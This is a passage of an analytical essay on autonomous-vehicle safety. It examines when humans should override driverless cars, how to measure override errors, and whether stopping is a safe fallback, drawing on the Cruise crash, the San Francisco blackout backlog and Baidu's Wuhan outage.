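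A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows the appeal of letting the vehicle handle emergency braking. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. A driverless Waymo car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the car would then have hit her with more than five times the energy.

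Waymo's estimate compares how the car and a human driver would react from the same starting speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car behaved appropriately for a school zone at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver might have judged 17 miles per hour too fast beside a double-parked SUV, and a slower car might have stopped before reaching the girl. Even if the vehicle should control emergency braking, it doesn't follow that it should have the final say on how fast to approach a school.

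Supporters of human final authority reply that Atkins's safeguard can fail because the system that predicts grave risk may itself have misread the scene. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crews tried to counter it but failed, and 346 people died. A car that suppressed its driver's steering because of a false detection would fail in the same way.

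They also argue that people respond to reasons that sensors may never supply, such as the fact that a child who has just run across the road has a younger brother. Atkins accepts much of this, writing that human ingenuity is critical when the automation meets something it isn't prepared for. As long as the law holds a driver responsible for the car, it seems unfair for the car to override the driver's correction.

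This argument is persuasive for decisions that leave time to think, but much less so for a driver who is about to steer into a motorcyclist. The hard cases are those where there is no time to think and the car is wrong. The car could reduce the harm from its mistakes in these cases by resisting the driver's steering firmly without blocking it, so that a driver who is sure can still overpower the resistance. It could also take only actions that do little harm if mistaken. Braking gently for a vehicle that isn't there usually does less harm than preventing the driver from leaving a closed lane.

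### Which records would settle the question

Finding out who is right more often requires judging each decision by what was happening on the road, not by whose decision prevailed. Every encounter then falls into one of four groups.

| | The vehicle's plan was safe | The vehicle's plan was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The person overrode it | Mistaken override | Useful override |
| The person let it continue | Correct restraint | Missed error |

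Public records cover parts of this table poorly and the rest hardly at all. Crash reports capture a few mistaken overrides and missed errors. Disengagement counts combine useful overrides with mistaken ones, and the counts themselves are open to dispute. In a footnote to its letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites a former Waymo remote operator who said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The operator and Waymo may have meant different things by the word, so it needs a definition before any counts are compared.

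The same letters asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Aurora did not describe any such event or say that there had been none. But it wrote that it records every remote session, links it to the specialist who handled it, and reviews the recordings to improve its product. At least one company therefore has the evidence needed to count wrong answers.

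The record of each override or answer should include who started the intervention, what the vehicle planned, what the person did instead, and how much time each had. Engineers could then simulate the vehicle's original plan, as Waymo did after the motorcycle crash, using several assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Independent reviewers should judge both plans without knowing which one came from the person.

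A random sample of 1,000 unrequested overrides would measure a success rate of 4% to within about 1.2 percentage points. Missed errors are much harder to find. In the invented example, the person misses 10 errors in 100,000 encounters, so reviewers who watched 1,000 random recordings would probably find none. They could search more efficiently by running newer software on old recordings and reviewing the moments when it would have acted differently. They could also use cameras on school buses, which record violations whether or not anyone noticed them. Koopman notes that Austin has so many reports mainly because its buses have these cameras.

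A company could also measure human error by requiring a second remote assistant to agree before a stopped car proceeds, if neither assistant can see the other's answer. If each assistant errs independently 2% of the time, they would disagree on about 4% of questions, and reviewers could check who was right. Reviewers would also need to check some of the agreed answers, because two people looking at the same poor camera angle may make the same mistake.

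## Whether stopping is a safe substitute for a human decision

Making a stopped car wait for a second opinion does little harm if the car is somewhere it can safely stay. Driverless designs depend on the same condition. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car stops or waits for advice when its software is uncertain, and its maker counts that as the safe choice. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but a stopped car is an obstacle, sometimes to an ambulance or to traffic moving at 65 miles per hour.

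### What a car in doubt can do

Short of carrying on as normal, a car has four main options.

| Option | Where it works best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | A slow street, for a few seconds, or any place where moving could hurt someone | Traffic hits the car from behind, or the car blocks an emergency vehicle |
| Pull over to the kerb or shoulder | Where there is clear space nearby | The car hits or drags something it has not detected |
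| Leave the road, by an exit or into a car park | A freeway, if the car can still drive reliably | The car must keep driving with a fault, and the refuge may be unsafe |
| Continue slowly | Where stopping would strand the car in fast traffic or a junction | The hazard may be on the road ahead |

The danger of stopping in a lane depends heavily on the speed of traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, and 104 metres from 65. Most drivers on a city street will see a stopped car in time, but on a freeway just past a bend they may not. If a driver at 65 miles per hour hits a car moving at 30, the closing speed is 35 and the impact has less than a third of the energy of hitting a stationary car. Driving slowly to the next exit can therefore be safer than stopping, provided the car's sensors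 still work. It is the worst choice if the system can't determine whether there are workers in the lane.

Even stopping on a shoulder carries some risk. American truck drivers who stop there normally have to set out warning devices such as reflective triangles, but a truck with nobody aboard can't do this. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that federal regulators now let driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder.

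Pulling off the road in a storm is a good rule only for a car that can recognise deep water, because the place it chooses to stop can be flooded. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride that Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, took in a May storm. The car tried to pull over for safety, entered a flooded church car park and got stuck. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. The 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Knudsen said an agent twice had to reverse the car out, but Waymo says its staff don't drive its cars remotely, so the agent may have proposed a path instead.

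A stopped car may not stay in a stable state, either. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock on 4 July 2026 until their batteries failed.

California's rules call a minimal risk condition a "low-risk operating condition", as quoted in CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a ruling by the state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The definition doesn't specify how low the risk must be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard in the SAE definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that if a car awaiting advice just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at Level 3. The classification matters because the case for removing the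 driver depends on the car reaching safety unaided.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was pulling out of traffic with the pedestrian underneath.

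The safest option here was to stay still in the lane, where the car had already stopped, although pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. There was no need to decide within a second or two whether to move, so a remote employee could have looked through the cameras while traffic waited behind, perhaps for a minute.

A car that has touched a person should probably stay stopped until a human has checked the scene, including by talking to someone on the street if possible, because cameras may not show what is under the car. Stopping works well here to give a human time to decide, but it would have been a poor substitute for that decision because the car had misclassified the crash and nothing would have triggered a request for help.

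California's DMV pulled Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. General Motors eventually shut the robotaxi service down.

### The San Francisco blackout

Stopping to wait for a human decision failed on a much larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but in some cases a car sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation before proceeding and waits for the answer.

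The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later. Waymo said the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited. The company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that some outside experts had first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection.

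This timeline combines the two most detailed accounts, Waymo's January filing with the utilities commission (Waymo, 2026) and the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The start time is the power company's, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | The power company records the start of a significant outage |
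| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic and they have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
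| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports than at any other time |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the other 63 cases, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority.

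Waymo adds that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a queue at a busy merge, and that a stop in the data does not prove the car needed help. This is fair, but the backlog doesn't explain every case. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge in requests, at a time when Waymo says its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals.

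The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In the same hour, a Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The city had sent companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo. Seven reports described cars stalled in front of city transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, and believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy.

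During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive, sending five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The blackout does not fully excuse the hotline's failure, because dispatchers had also made five fruitless calls to it on one afternoon in June 2025, and it took a text from the mayor to fix that problem too.

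### How a queue of questions grows

A cautious rule can stop a fleet if cars request help faster than remote assistants can respond. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 assistants, about as many as Waymo had on duty in February 2026, serve 3,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. If every car meets 30 dark traffic signals an hour and requests help at one in ten of them, that makes 3 requests per car, or 9,000 an hour, and the backlog grows by 600 an hour.

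It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car meets no new signals. Each answer sends a car off for another 20 minutes of driving before its next request, so the backlog levels off when

cars stopped = fleet − (answers per hour × hours of driving between requests)

which is 3,000 − (8,400 × ⅓), or 200 cars.

| Cars ask at | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
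|---|---|---|---|
| 1 signal in 20 | 40 minutes | 37 | 30 seconds |
| 1 signal in 10 | 20 minutes | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 signal in 5 | 10 minutes | 1,600 | 11 minutes |

Doubling how often cars ask a human for help, from one signal in ten to one in five, produces eight times as many stopped cars. A company could operate for years just below the limit without noticing a problem.

The real event doesn't quite fit this model. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer within the same hour, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer could have kept up. So the answers must have taken much longer, or few assistants were free, or the cars also sent many requests about the gridlock itself, or the system assigned requests badly. Smith, who had seen inadequate systems for managing requests elsewhere in the industry, raised the last possibility and warned that poor queuing could cause worse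 delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo has not published its response times for that evening, though the public would probably learn more from them than from any other single number.

### Why the requests come together

On an ordinary day, a request about a parked lorry in Phoenix is unrelated to one about a blocked lane in Los Angeles. If a fleet averages 1,000 unrelated requests an hour, the hourly total typically varies by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so staffing 10% above the average covers almost every hour.

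A blackout removes that protection. Hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same unusual sight at once, and each sends the same question. The stopped cars then block other robotaxis, as Smith noticed in the footage, and the blocked cars send questions of their own. The order of the answers then matters, because an answer to a car at the back of a jam is useless until somebody has released the one in front. The same event may also disable mobile networks or the company's buildings.

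A company that staffs for its average hour will therefore have too few assistants when its cars obstruct traffic most. In the illustration, keeping up with cars that request help at one signal in five would take 150 assistants, more than half of whom would be idle on most days. Keeping staff on call would help. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

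Reducing the number of requests that cars send to staff takes less work than answering more of them. When an employee marks a district as blacked out, that one decision applies to every car there. Operators already make this kind of decision in advance about flooded roads. Waymo has since built a tool for marking blackouts and an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It also told supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking urgent problems.

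The cars could also take the queue into account. A car should request help with a minor doubt only when an answer is likely to come quickly, because a 20-second wait is reasonable but ten minutes in the middle of a junction is not. If the wait is likely to be long, the car should first move somewhere harmless. When the doubt is about a child or a person on the ground, requesting help is justified however long the queue is.

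If the company has its cars ask humans fewer questions, the cars must rely more on their own reading of the scene, which also carries a risk. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. A car programmed to treat dark signals as four-way stops must still recognise when an officer wants it to wait. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manually controlled intersections, described by Hogan, suggests that its cars did not do this reliably.

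### What the critics wanted

Philip Koopman, quoted by The Business Journal (2025), called the blackout an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The timeline supports this. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, because cancelling new rides does not take cars off the street. Waymo also let trips in progress finish so that riders would reach their destinations. But an operator that waits until the streets are jammed has to drive its cars back through that traffic.

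Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit conditions for large fleets, and Koopman's main worry is an earthquake. The law professor Matthew Wansley has proposed requiring companies to rehearse emergencies in simulations. San Francisco asked the utilities commission for something similar, including plans that companies test with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. The commission has been slow to take this up. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal issued in September in the same proceeding, covers topics such as permit exemptions and airports but has no section on stoppages or emergency planning.

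### More than 100 cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (figures from Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides.

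Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police said nobody was hurt and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely. Baidu gave no explanation at the time.

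If Zhu is right, the Wuhan incident is stronger evidence than the San Francisco one against relying on a stop. Waymo's cars waited too long for responses to their queries, whereas Baidu's would have been driving normally until they lost a connection that a driverless car is not supposed to need for safety. Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road is about the worst of the four options, and the absence of injuries is probably due largely to other drivers.

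China responded to the Baidu outage by suspending new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which also prevented Baidu's competitors from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

### Whether most stops are harmless

Companies can reply that these are rare failures and that nearly all stops end without harm. The 96% of San Francisco stoppages that ended by themselves support them, and so does a case in Austin in March 2026. A Waymo car on its way to a passenger blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting. An officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers, and the car was out of the way within minutes, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. The local ambulance service said its crews train for this. (By another account, from Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused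 Waymos*, the ambulance had to reverse and take a different route.)

They can also point to Waymo's safety comparison, which estimated that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer every five million miles. Stops would have to cause about one serious injury every five million miles to cancel that benefit, and nothing on the public record comes close to that rate. San Francisco did not say whether the patient who waited an extra 40 minutes was harmed.

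This is a good argument for allowing driverless cars in general, but it doesn't show that their stops are safe. A crash comparison would not include a patient who died because a stopped car delayed an ambulance. In the 96% figure, a car that drove off after 40 minutes counts the same as one that left after two. The average is also a poor guide to what would happen in an earthquake, when hundreds of cars might block streets that the city needs clear.

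Human drivers block ambulances too, and in the Austin video some of them left the crew little room. But nobody seems to have counted such obstructions in the same way for human and driverless cars. San Francisco compared its 42 incidents with a normal Saturday for driverless cars, not with human drivers. Elon Musk said the blackout did not affect Tesla's taxis in the city, which had human drivers on board, but he runs a rival company and was describing a different fleet. Human drivers at dark signals may freeze or barge through, but they at least fail separately, because 800 of them aren't waiting for the same office to answer.

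In July 2026, the US road safety regulator said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, objects that police and firefighters have become "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replies that responders asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it would rather the cars cleared the lane themselves.

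### What to measure

San Francisco has asked for the number, duration and location of stops. Companies already report stoppages to the state but can claim that the reports are confidential. In early January, Waymo told regulators that its blackout figures were trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the totals three weeks later but still declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

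A useful record would add whether the car was in a travel lane, the speed limit there, whether it had sent a request, and how long the answer took. It should give the slowest 1% of stops and the largest number of cars stopped at once, because an average would hide an evening like 20 December.

Comparable data on human drivers is missing but would be fairly easy to collect. Dispatchers could log every vehicle that delays an ambulance or fire engine, whether it had a driver, and how many minutes were lost. Dividing those minutes by the miles each kind of vehicle drives in the city would show whether driverless cars cause more delay per mile than cars with drivers.

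A company could use small outages to test whether its cars should stop less. Where the software is already nearly sure that a dark junction is clear, the company could randomly let half the cars proceed and make the other half ask remote assistance first, then compare delays and near misses. To test the worst case, it would need to run a drill with safety drivers aboard, turn off the signals on a test site and cut off remote assistance. If nearly all the cars left the travel lanes on their own, stopping would be a reasonable substitute for a human decision even when nobody answers. If they stayed in the junctions, they would still need a person, and the company would have to guarantee that one is available in a disaster.
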